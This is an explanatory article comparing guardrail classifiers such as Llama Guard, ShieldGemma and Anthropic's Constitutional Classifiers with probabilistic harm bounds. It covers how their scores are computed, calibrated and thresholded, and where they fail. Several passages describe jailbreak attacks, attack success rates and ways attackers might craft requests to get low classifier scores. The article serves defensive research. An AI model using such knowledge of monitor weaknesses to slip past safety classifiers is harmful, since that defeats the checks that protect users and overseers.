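# How guardrail classifiers such as Llama Guard and Constitutional Classifiers differ from probabilistic bounds on harm

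## What do a guardrail classifier and a harm bound each say about a request?

A guardrail classifier is a machine-learning model that checks a request to a language model, the answer, or both, and determines whether to block them. Companies use these classifiers to back up the guarded model, which writes the answers and is itself trained to refuse dangerous requests. Meta released Llama Guard for anyone to download in 2023, and Google did the same with ShieldGemma in 2024. Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

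A harm bound is an upper limit on the probability of harm from a given request or action, and it holds with stated confidence under stated assumptions. Interest in such bounds grew out of dissatisfaction with testing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls present safety tests spot checks because a system that passes them may still misbehave in a situation nobody thought to test. He would rather estimate the risk in each case, just before the system acts. Kezins and Ekka (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, similarly criticize guardrail classifiers, which may look good in tests but "provide no formal guarantees".

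### Where a classifier sits

In the simplest arrangement, the classifier reads the request first, and if it flags the request, the guarded model never receives it. A classifier can also read the finished answer before the user does, but then the user has to wait for the whole answer. Chat products therefore need a classifier that checks the answer as the guarded model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that makes a new prediction at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the prediction gets too high. The newer version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless until you know what the user asked.

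The classifier bases its verdict on a score between 0 and 1. The deployer sets a threshold, and the system blocks any exchange that scores above it or sends the exchange to a further check. An exchange that scores 0.83 is blocked at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

The classifier will make some errors wherever the threshold is set. A miss is a harmful exchange that it lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it blocks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of a false alarm as the probability of an alarm given that the exchange is safe, and the risk of a miss as the probability of no alarm given that it is unsafe. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

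A classifier's misses are more dangerous because people search for them deliberately. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a guarded model to produce content its safeguards should block. Sharma and colleagues worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain, because a dangerous project has many steps and someone without training would need reliable help with most of them. Developers look for such weaknesses by red teaming, which means paying or inviting people to defeat a safeguard and measuring how far they get.

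### Five statements about one request

Suppose a user asks how to purify a certain chemical. Laboratories buy it for ordinary work, and it also appears on some lists of restricted substances. The user gives no reason for asking. The sample rules that Sharma and colleagues print permit explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and they forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals, so a careful person could hesitate over this one. Here are five things that somebody might assert about it (the numbers are invented):

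- "Unsafe, category: illegal weapons."
- "Score: 0.83."
- "The probability that the answer will be unsafe is 30%."
- "Of all requests to this service, at most 1% on average will end in a harmful answer."
- "With 95% confidence, the probability that answering this request leads to harm is at most 0.1%."

Llama Guard was built to label text as "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", to add a line with the codes of the categories that the text violates (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). Such a label is false if the request does not belong in that category under the written policy, regardless of whether the user is a teacher or a poisoner. Llama Guard's training reflected this dependence on the policy. For some examples, its developers deleted the violated category from the instructions and changed the correct label to "safe", leaving the text unchanged. A deployer can act on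 a label at once by blocking the exchange, logging it, or choosing a reply that suits the category. But a bare label does not distinguish a borderline case from a blatant one. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, object to labels for this reason, especially early in an answer, when the same opening words could still lead to a safe answer or an unsafe one.

A score of 0.83 is the output of a calculation. In Llama Guard, it is the probability that the model gives to the first token of its verdict. Anyone can check the score by running the same model on the same text, but there is little to refute until someone adds a claim about what it means. Deployers can still use scores to rank exchanges, send the highest-scoring ones to human reviewers, and adjust the threshold until the classifier refuses an acceptable share of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, set thresholds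 so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. They call this calibration, as many papers do, but "threshold tuning" is less confusing, because setting how often a classifier refuses does not establish that a score of 0.83 means an 83% chance of anything.

If a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, about 10% of the cases it rates at 10% turn out harmful. Huang and colleagues show one way to define this probability. They stop the guarded model a few tokens into its answer, let it finish from that point 16 times, and use a separate model to judge each complete answer. If five of the 16 are unsafe, the target probability is about 31%. Testing a figure of 30% takes many cases, because a single answer, such as the one to the chemistry request, is either unsafe or not. If a classifier gives 30% to a thousand requests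 and only 50 of the answers turn out unsafe, its probabilities are wrong. A classifier can also fail less obviously, by giving a figure that is right for the thousand requests as a whole but much too low for the chemistry requests among them and too high for the rest.

Calibration lets the deployer weigh the harm of letting an unsafe answer through against the harm of refusing a harmless request. If the first is 50 times as bad as the second, blocking is the better choice whenever the probability of an unsafe answer exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. The chemistry request, at 30%, is well above that threshold. The same calculation with an uncalibrated score would give an unjustified threshold.

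An average guarantee is a proven ceiling on the rate of harm over many requests drawn from a stated source, so it covers the chemistry request only as one of many. *CORA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate phone apps, gives a typical example. The user sets a budget of 1%, and on average no more than 1% of the actions the agent takes by itself will be harmful, even if the underlying score is badly calibrated. The proof requires a sample of correctly labelled past cases and future cases that are exchangeable with them, which means roughly that shuffling old and new cases together would not change their statistics. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over the samples the deployer might have drawn, from a stronger one, which holds for all but a small chosen fraction of those samples.

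An average guarantee can still hold after several harmful answers. It fails if the long-run rate of harmful answers exceeds the ceiling, most likely because the incoming requests have changed, for example when people who have studied the classifier start sending requests unlike any in the sample. While the conditions hold, a deployer can promise customers or a regulator a maximum rate and adjust the threshold to stay within it. The guarantee is little help in judging a particular request. A ceiling of 1% on 10,000 requests allows 100 harmful answers, and the answer about purification may be one of them.

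Only the harm bound puts a guaranteed limit on the risk from this particular request. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives the bound for a given context and action. In brief, the bound comes from the highest probability of harm under any theory that the evidence leaves plausible, where a theory is one candidate description of how the world produces data and harm. The main assumption is that the true theory is among the candidates and had a probability above zero before the evidence came in.

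The bound of 0.1% is false if the true probability of harm is higher than 0.1%. This is hard to check, since an injury would not prove the bound false. Events with a probability of one in a thousand do happen, and the 95% confidence also allows for misleading evidence. If the true theory is not among the candidates, the bound is no longer justified, although it may still happen to be correct. A bound can also be true but uninformative, as a bound of 100% always is.

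With a tight bound, though, a deployer could do things that none of the other statements allow. The deployer could refuse any request whose bound exceeds a fixed limit, and could add bounds across requests. If a million answers each carry a probability of harm of at most one in ten million, the expected number of harmful outcomes is at most 0.1. The bounds can be added this way because a single confidence level in the 2024 theorem covers all the requests together. Adding them needs care when answers do damage only in combination. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that, under their own proposed guardrail, many individually acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect, and a deployer has to check or assume that they do not.

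### Three meanings of harm

So far "harm" has covered at least three different events: text that breaks a policy, an answer that would help a wrongdoer, and injury in the world. Their probabilities for the same request can lie very far apart. An answer about purifying the chemical might have a 90% chance of breaking a strict policy, a 1% chance of giving real help to somebody with bad intentions, and a one-in-ten-million chance of leading to an injury. (These figures are invented too, but a gap of several orders of magnitude is plausible when most people who ask about chemistry have ordinary reasons.)

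Developers train guardrail classifiers on text labelled by whether it breaks a policy. For Llama Guard, an in-house team at Meta labelled 13,997 requests and answers as safe or unsafe and sorted them into a written list of categories. For Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic had a language model generate examples from written rules about permitted and restricted content. Neither set of labels shows whether an answer helped anyone do harm. Using policy labels is sensible because people can label text in large quantities, and developers can't wait for injuries. But even a perfectly calibrated classifier trained on them would give the probability of a policy violation, not the probability of harm.

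How much a response helps a wrongdoer, known as uplift, depends on the person as well as the text. A passage from a school textbook may violate a strict policy and add nothing to what a poisoner could already do. An answer can also follow every rule and still supply the one step that somebody was missing. Sharma and colleagues list three conditions for significant uplift to a non-expert: the information must be reliably accurate, because the person cannot verify it; the model must help with the vast majority of the person's questions; and the answers must be detailed and specific. By that standard, one answer about purification would rarely provide significant uplift.

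Injury happens further down the causal chain than a request, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate it. The paper starts with how long red teamers take to get harmful requests answered. It then estimates how much those answers would raise an amateur's chance of success and combines this with how long such people are willing to keep trying. The result is an expected amount of damage, which could be measured in deaths per year or money lost.

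A harm bound can refer to any of these events, because the mathematics requires only that an event either happens or does not. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a model's answer to one fixed request is harmful, where "harmful" means that a classifier, a word filter or a human moderator labels it so. The bound is rigorous, but it concerns only text. In the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the designers choose an event in the world, such as an AI system escaping human oversight, and the paper treats this as a normative choice that people have to make. The paper's guardrail compares the predicted odds of that event if the system answers with the odds if it does not, and withholds the answer when answering would raise the odds too much. This comparison is reasonable for the chemistry request,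 since a determined user might find the same information in a library.

Deciding whether to release a model requires a claim about harm, so Clymer and colleagues make their main claim that expected large-scale harm stays below a chosen level. A sufficiently tight harm bound would support that claim directly. A low rate of policy-breaking text supports it only when combined with estimates of what the answers add and how often attempts succeed.

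## How do Llama Guard and ShieldGemma reach a verdict, and is their score a probability?

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models retrained for a single job. Given some text, any language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Both classifiers put the request or answer inside a longer prompt that allows the reply to begin with only one of two words, and the probabilities of those words decide the verdict.

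### Llama Guard

Inan and colleagues started from the version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They chose this version, the smallest of three, mainly because it is cheap to run. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on examples of the new task. The requests in these examples came from a harmlessness dataset that Anthropic had published, and one of Meta's own models wrote the answers, some cooperative and some refusals. They used three quarters of the labelled examples for training and the rest for testing. Training took only 500 steps, about one pass through the data.

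Llama Guard's prompt begins with the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the agent's. It then lists numbered hazard categories, with a description of what each one permits and forbids. The 2023 version had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, and self-harm. The rest of the prompt contains the conversation and an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line.

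Checking requests and checking answers are separate tasks because either can be harmful when the other is not. In an example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. The request is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning. A single model handles both tasks, and only the wording of the prompt changes. In the current format, described in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the prompt for checking a request must leave out the answer, while the prompt for checking an answer must include the request as context.

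Because the categories are part of the prompt, a deployer can rewrite them without retraining the model. Inan and colleagues prepared the model for this by shuffling the category numbers between training examples, so that it could not memorize that category 3 means crime.

Llama Guard's score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the first word of its output. If the software always picks the most likely token, as the sample code in Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* does, the classifier writes "unsafe" whenever that word is more probable than "safe", which amounts to a fixed threshold of about 0.5. A deployer who wants a different threshold has to read the probability instead of the word. To score a single hazard, the deployer can list only that category in the prompt.

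Inan and colleagues measured how well these scores separate harmful text from harmless text. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags. A lower threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds, and a perfect classifier gets 1. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945 for requests and 0.953 for answers, compared with 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service. That comparison favored Llama Guard because the test labels followed the policy on which Meta had trained it. On a test set built around OpenAI's policy, OpenAI's service did slightly better, with 0.856 against Llama Guard's 0.847. Adding two to four examples per category to the prompt raised Llama Guard's AUPRC to 0.872.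 Both did worse on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots that neither company had trained on, where Llama Guard got 0.626 and OpenAI's service got 0.588.

Later versions kept the method but covered more. Llama Guard 3, described in Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, replaced the six categories with 13 hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that writes shared benchmarks, and added a fourteenth for attempts to abuse tools that run code. It works in eight languages. On Meta's English test of answers, it wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless ones, compared with 8.1% for Llama Guard 2. A separate version added images. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, is the latest that Meta lists. It has 12 billion parameters and can check text and several images at once. Meta made it by removing parts of the larger Llama 4 Scout and training the remaining model on data from the text and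 image versions of Llama Guard 3, along with new multilingual and multi-image examples.

Meta's figures for these versions also show how much a result depends on the test. In Meta's test of Llama Guard 3, the model caught 93% of harmful English answers. Meta tested Llama Guard 4 on a different in-house test, where it caught 69% and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless answers. Meta reports that the 69% is 4 points higher than Llama Guard 3's result, so Llama Guard 3 must have caught about 65% on the newer test. The newer figures give each hazard category equal weight, which may explain part of the drop from 93%. Harder examples probably explain some of the rest.

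### ShieldGemma

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) built the classifiers in *ShieldGemma* on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They complained that some existing classifiers gave only a binary verdict, so deployers could not choose their own thresholds.

Llama Guard can check a whole list of hazards at once, but ShieldGemma checks one at a time. Its prompt contains the request (and the answer, if there is one), a single principle such as "No Hate Speech", and a question about whether the text violates that principle. The reply has to start with "Yes" or "No". The prompt also includes an instruction to reason step by step after that word, but the software normally stops at the first token, so the model doesn't write the reasoning. Zeng and colleagues strongly advise against letting it write more, because they trained it to classify and gave it no extra safety training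 for conversation.

ShieldGemma's training and test examples came from a pool of about 120,000 requests and request-answer pairs written by language models, plus 14,000 examples from a public Anthropic dataset. Having people label them all would have been expensive, so the team selected 15,000. It favored examples to which an earlier Gemma model gave a probability of violation close to 0.5, but kept some confident cases in case the model was wrong about them. Three people labelled each example, and the majority decided. The team trained on 10,500 examples, to match the size of Llama Guard's training set, and tested on the other 4,500.

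On two outside benchmarks, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma model averaged an AUPRC of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the original Llama Guard. The largest ShieldGemma model beat the smallest by less than two points. *Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) announced Google's ShieldGemma 2, a 4-billion-parameter classifier that applies the same "Yes" and "No" scoring to images. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* still lists the 2024 models for text. Other companies have also released classifiers, including Mistral AI, whose *Introducing Shieldstral* presents an open 3-billion-parameter model for text and images.

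### From two logits to a verdict

A language model does not produce probabilities directly. It first computes a raw number for each token, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. To get ShieldGemma's score, the software takes the logits for "Yes" and "No", ignores all the others, and applies this formula:

score = e^Yes / (e^Yes + e^No)

Suppose the logit for "Yes" is 12 and the logit for "No" is 11. The softmax score for "Yes" is then e^12 / (e^12 + e^11), which simplifies to e / (e + 1), or about 0.731. The sample code in Google's *shieldgemma-2b* prints this score for its example. Logits of 3 and 2 would give the same result, because the score depends only on the gap between them.

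The last step is a comparison. In *shield gemma*, a piece of open-source code from Mozilla.ai that connects the classifier to other software, a text passes if its score is below the threshold and fails otherwise. Here is how four gaps turn out at two thresholds:

| "Yes" logit minus "No" logit | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | pass | pass |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | block | pass |
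| 1 | 0.73 | block | pass |
| 3 | 0.95 | block | block |

Zeng and colleagues give a more general formula with two extra settings: a temperature, T, which divides the logarithms of the two words' probabilities before the calculation, and a constant, α, which pulls every score towards 0.5. They used T = 1 and α = 0 in their tests, which reduces the formula to the simple one above. With T = 2, the example's score falls from 0.73 to 0.62. With T = 1 and α = 0.1, it falls to 0.69 (assuming the model gives next to no probability to any other word). The request and the model's computations are the same in all three cases. If the score is supposed to be the probability that the text breaks the policy, at most one of these settings can be right for this request, and finding out which requires labelled cases.

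To get one score for all hazards, Zeng and colleagues take the highest of the separate scores. But if a text has a 30% chance of being hate speech and an independent 30% chance of being harassment, the chance that it is at least one of the two is 51%, while the highest score would be 0.30. So even if each separate score were a perfectly calibrated probability, the combined score would tend to be too low.

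### What would make the score a probability?

The score is the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" or "Yes" as its next word. A deployer wants the probability that the text breaks the policy, and the score gives that only if it is calibrated.

Training gives some reason to expect calibrated scores. Fine-tuning penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word. If 70% of a group of similar training examples are labeled "unsafe", the average penalty on that group is lowest when the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.7. With enough data, the scores should therefore be calibrated on text like the training text. But a model with billions of parameters can also reduce the penalty by memorizing its few thousand training examples, which pushes its scores closer to 0 and 1 than they should be on new examples.

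AUPRC can't show whether the scores are calibrated probabilities, because it depends only on how they rank the examples. Squaring every Llama Guard score would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25 but leave the order and the AUPRC unchanged, even though at most one of the two sets of scores could be calibrated.

Researchers therefore use other measures, of which the commonest is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It starts from the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own verdict, so that a score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "safe". The researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were correct. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

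ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts. Sixty have an average confidence of 95%, but only 48 of them (80%) are correct, a gap of 15 points. The other 40 have an average confidence of 70%, and 30 of them (75%) are correct, a gap of 5 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the verdicts, so it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

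A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. If half of all requests are harmful, a classifier that scores every request 0.5 has an ECE of zero but cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

The Brier score penalizes the useless classifier. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Lower is better on both measures. A prediction of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the text is harmful and 0.81 if it isn't. Always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. To do better, a classifier has to tell harmful text from harmless text and also give sensible probabilities.

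### Overconfident classifiers

In October 2024, Liu, Huang and colleagues published the first broad test of calibration in these classifiers, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine classifiers, including the first three versions of Llama Guard but not ShieldGemma, on 12 public datasets. For each classifier, they converted the logits of the two verdict words into probabilities with the formula above and computed the ECE against the datasets' own labels.

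They regard an ECE above 10% as poor, and every classifier's average was above that. For requests, WildGuard, an open classifier, had the lowest average, at 14.4%. Meta's models improved with each version, from 28.5% for the first Llama Guard to 22.9% for the second and 16.1% for the third. Their calibration on answers did not improve, with averages of 22.7%, 23.2% and 24.0%. The classifiers were usually overconfident. On one set of requests that the researchers examined closely, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%, but the share of correct verdicts was well below that.

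Some of this error may be disagreement about policy. Each dataset has its own definition of harmful text, so a classifier that correctly applies Meta's categories will look confidently wrong wherever the dataset's definition differs. The figures therefore partly reflect the choice of datasets, though the error still matters to a deployer whose policy also differs from Meta's.

Other results are harder to explain this way. Liu and colleagues grouped answers to jailbreak attempts by the model that wrote them, and found that the first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from another model, Solar. Meta had trained Llama Guard on answers from its own Llama models, so its confidence was most reliable on answers from a closely related model. A classifier can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. WildGuard was the best of the classifiers at recognizing jailbreak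 requests, with an F1 of 92.8% (F1 combines precision and recall into one number), but its ECE on them was 34.9%.

Two small experiments suggest where the errors come from. In one, researchers replaced the request with the single word "unsafe", which is harmless. The first Llama Guard gave it only an 18% probability of being safe, compared with 76% for a blank space. In the other, they replaced the answers to 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests with a blank space. Llama Guard 3 was supposed to judge the answer, so it should have called all 200 safe. Instead, it gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after the safe requests and 16% after the unsafe ones, which means much of its score came from the request.

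Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the scores without retraining the models. They used temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number chosen on labelled examples so that overconfident scores move towards 0.5, but leaves every verdict at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged. They chose the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to all the others. This lowered the calibration error on answers from 22.7% to 19.4% for the first Llama Guard and from 24.0% to 22.0% for Llama Guard 3. It raised the error for MD-Judge, which had been the lowest, from 11.4% to 14.5%.

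Another repair, contextual calibration, needs no labels. The researcher gives the classifier a blank input, measures its bias towards one verdict, and corrects all its other scores for that bias. This can fail badly. WildGuard gives a blank request a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200 for every request. WildGuard then calls nearly everything unsafe, which is right only when nearly all the requests are harmful. Its error fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on two datasets made up of harmful requests, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's mixed dataset.

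### Training for calibration

These repairs all start from a classifier trained to give verdicts. In work from August 2026, Huang and colleagues instead trained ProbGuard from the beginning to output a probability. Its target is the share of 16 sampled continuations of an answer's first few tokens that turn out unsafe.

ProbGuard also receives more than the text itself. At each step, the guarded model computes probabilities for many possible next tokens and then picks one. Llama Guard would receive only the chosen token, while ProbGuard receives the 50 most probable tokens and their probabilities, blended into a single list of numbers per step. Those probabilities may show when the guarded model was close to refusing but happened not to. The method does not need access to the guarded model's internal workings, so one trained ProbGuard can work with different guarded models if they reveal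 their token probabilities.

For training, Huang and colleagues used 3,000 harmful requests and stopped the answers after 5 to 15 tokens. They then tested ProbGuard on 1,000 other requests from each of three datasets, with three guarded models, and compared it with 13 rival methods. Most of the comparisons used the first ten tokens of an answer. With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as the guarded model and one of the three datasets, the results were:

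| Classifier | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | 0.014 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-stream | 0.115 | 9.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.152 | 15.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.401 | 42.0% |

Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, ProbGuard's average Brier score was about 80% lower than the best rival's, and its average ECE was about 72% lower. The lead was sometimes narrow. For example, on the same dataset with Google's Gemma 2 as the guarded model, Qwen3Guard-stream had an ECE of 0.9% and ProbGuard had 0.7%. This may be because Gemma 2 refuses most of these requests, which would make a low predicted probability of harm nearly always right.

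These Brier scores are not comparable with ordinary ones, because Huang and colleagues measure each prediction against the share of unsafe continuations rather than a single outcome of 0 or 1. If an answer has a 31% chance of turning out unsafe, a classifier that correctly predicts 0.31 would have an ordinary Brier score of about 0.21 over many such cases, because individual outcomes vary. Under their definition, it would score close to zero. A classifier that always predicted 0.5 would score no worse than 0.25 under the same definition, so Llama Guard 3's score of 0.401 is worse than it would get by always predicting 0.5.

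But Llama Guard 3 was trained to judge whether a message breaks a policy, while ProbGuard predicts how an answer will end. The first ten tokens of a dangerous answer are often a polite opening, so calling them safe is correct as a judgment of the text. The same mismatch affects ShieldGemma. Qwen3Guard-stream is a fairer comparison because its makers designed it to follow answers as they unfold, and ProbGuard's Brier score was still about eight times lower in the results above. The experiment therefore supports using ProbGuard to predict where an answer is heading. It is weak evidence of how well calibrated Llama Guard 3 is on finished answers, for which the 24% that Liu and colleagues found is better evidence.

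A more basic limit is that another model decides which continuations are unsafe. Huang and colleagues trained their own judge, CalibEval, because having commercial models judge every sample would have been slow and expensive. CalibEval agreed with the labels of one dataset on 94.3% of answers. It wrongly labeled 5.8% of the safe answers unsafe, compared with 41.4% for GPT-5 on the same answers. With GPT-5 as the judge, the "probability of an unsafe answer" would have been very different for many of the same requests. ProbGuard's training and its calibration test both used CalibEval, so the test could not reveal errors that CalibEval makes consistently.

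This matters most for small probabilities. Suppose the guarded model always answers some kind of request safely. If CalibEval errs on these answers as often as it did on the dataset, it will still label about 6% of the continuations unsafe, and ProbGuard will learn a risk of about 6% instead of zero. The sample of 16 also adds noise. When Huang and colleagues compared it with a sample of 128, the safe-or-unsafe decision changed in 3.6% of cases. Training on thousands of examples can average out the sampling noise, but not the judge's consistent mistakes. A deployer who needs to distinguish a risk of 1% from a risk of 0.01% could not rely on these targets.

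ProbGuard worked well as a practical filter when Huang and colleagues ran six known kinds of jailbreak against Qwen3-8B, using two sets of 100 harmful requests. Without a classifier, the attacks succeeded on average 54% of the time on one set and 38% on the other. With ProbGuard reading the first ten tokens, each attack succeeded on no more than one request in either set. These attacks targeted Qwen3-8B's own refusals, though, and an attacker who knew about ProbGuard might do better.

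### The same score where harm is rare

Even if a classifier's scores are perfectly calibrated on its test data, they can be far off in use, because harmful requests are much rarer among real users than in the data. In Llama Guard's labelled set, 48% of the requests and 53% of the answers were unsafe. About 41% of ShieldGemma's test examples broke some policy. Balanced data like this makes sense for training, since a model trained on data with one harmful example in 10,000 would learn very little about harm.

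If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on data in which half the requests are harmful, a request it scores at 0.9 in that data has 9 to 1 odds of being harmful. Because the data contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a score of 0.9 must be nine times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones.

Now suppose the deployer's service receives one harmful request in 10,000. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. If 9% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones score about 0.9, then 9 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones will get that score. The chance that a request with that score is harmful is 9 in 10,008, or about 0.09%. The chance is this low because harmless requests are so common that the 1% scoring about 0.9 vastly outnumber all the harmful requests, even though the classifier is as good at telling the two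 kinds apart as before.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem in the form of odds:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × how many times likelier the score is for a harmful request

Here the odds before are 1 to 9,999 and the multiplier is 9, so the odds after are 9 to 9,999. A deployer who knows the true share of harmful requests can make this correction by subtracting 9.2 (the natural logarithm of 9,999) from the gap between the two logits.

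The correction can change what the deployer should do. In the previous section's example, letting an unsafe answer through was 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, so blocking made sense above a probability of about 2%. A score of 0.9 taken at face value is far above that, but the corrected probability is far below it, so the request should go through. Blocking would be worthwhile only if the score reached about 0.995. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right score threshold would be about 0.5. A threshold that is reasonable for preventing catastrophes can therefore be much too strict for catching rude jokes, at least if both are equally rare.

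All this assumes that the deployer knows how common harmful requests are and that those requests resemble the ones in the training data, and either assumption could be wrong. If a group of attackers arrived and one request in 100 became harmful, the same score of 0.9 would mean about an 8% probability of harm, some 90 times higher than before they arrived. The attackers would also choose their words to get low scores, so a low score would be much less reassuring than it was in testing. Even a calibrated probability is a best estimate, whereas a harm bound also has to allow for the chance that the estimate is too low.

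## How do Constitutional Classifiers decide what to block?

Constitutional Classifiers cover a few subjects, mainly weapons that could kill on a large scale, rather than the long list of everyday hazards that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma cover. Anthropic designed its classifiers expecting skilled people to try to get past them. Like the other two, they decide what to block by comparing a score with a threshold, but Anthropic makes their training examples differently, and they must keep scoring an answer while the guarded model is still writing it.

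### From written rules to training examples

A constitution here is a list of rules in plain English about what the guarded model may and may not discuss. The one that Sharma and colleagues print for chemical weapons forbids conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponizing the most tightly controlled chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as help with evading export controls or suppliers' checks. The much longer list of permitted content includes ordinary chemistry, such as cooking and high-school lab work, and requests on other subjects that share words with the forbidden ones, such as the purification of natural gas. It also includes harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry. A classifier trained on these rules should let a request for a fake ID through and leave the guarded model to refuse it.

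Language models generate training examples from the rules. One model, which Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse, writes requests in each category and then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. Further steps translate and paraphrase the examples or rewrite them as known jailbreaks, so that the classifier trains on the same content in many forms. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless requests and answers collected from contractors, not from its users.

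The permitted list also helps the classifier catch attacks. When Sharma and colleagues included examples made from it in training, detection of jailbreaks improved by over 40%. These examples help even though they contain no attacks on the forbidden subject, because the researchers compare classifiers at a fixed rate of false alarms. A classifier that gives high scores to ordinary chemistry questions needs a high threshold to stay within that rate, and more harmful requests then fall below it.

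Because the training examples come from rules, Anthropic can change what the classifier blocks without relabelling everything by hand. It did so in August 2026 for Claude Fable 5, which had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the constitution with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, the retrained classifier blocked about 85% fewer biology requests.

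Nobody checks most of the labels, so if a model writes a supposedly harmless example that is close to a forbidden category, the classifier learns from a doubtful label. Sharma and colleagues had this problem with automated red teaming, in which a language model generates new attacks. They used its output to train their prototype but left it out of the improved version's training data, because the "benign" examples were too similar to the forbidden content and made the data noisier.

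### The 2025 system

The first generation had an input classifier for requests and an output classifier for answers. The input classifier works much like Llama Guard, but its prompt ends mid-sentence, and the score comes from the probability of the words that would complete the sentence with a harmful verdict. It blocks requests about forbidden subjects. It also blocks attempts to set up coded communication on any subject, because the output classifier might not be able to decode the answer.

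Anthropic built the improved version from a model trained only to predict general text. Models with the usual safety training made worse classifiers. Sharma and colleagues suspect that these models had already been trained on a broader definition of harm than the constitution's. Such a model might, for example, classify all talk of explosives as harmful when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

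The output classifier's task is harder because it must judge unfinished text. It is a language model with a value head, a small added component that converts the model's internal state at each token into a logit and then a score. The score after 40 tokens is a prediction about the whole answer, including the part the guarded model has not yet written. In tests, a classifier that predicted the next word, as the input classifier does, was more accurate on answers too. Sharma and colleagues chose the value head because it was simpler to run at every token.

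They trained the output classifier to minimize this loss:

loss = λ × L_NTP(t₁…t_T) + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_T′)), summed over T′ = 1 to T

Here t₁…t_T are the tokens of the complete answer, y is 1 if that answer is harmful and 0 if not, and p is the score after the first T′ tokens. L_BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln p for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. It therefore penalizes the classifier at every token for the distance between its current score and the full answer's label. L_NTP is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token. Including it keeps the model training on its original task, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

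The score p in this formula can be the value head's score at the current token or the highest score so far (the running maximum). Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the value head gives 0.02, 0.10, 0.85 and 0.40 at four successive points. The system stops the answer at the third point, so the user never gets the rest and the later fall to 0.40 makes no difference. The running maximum matches this behavior because it stays at 0.85 at the fourth point.

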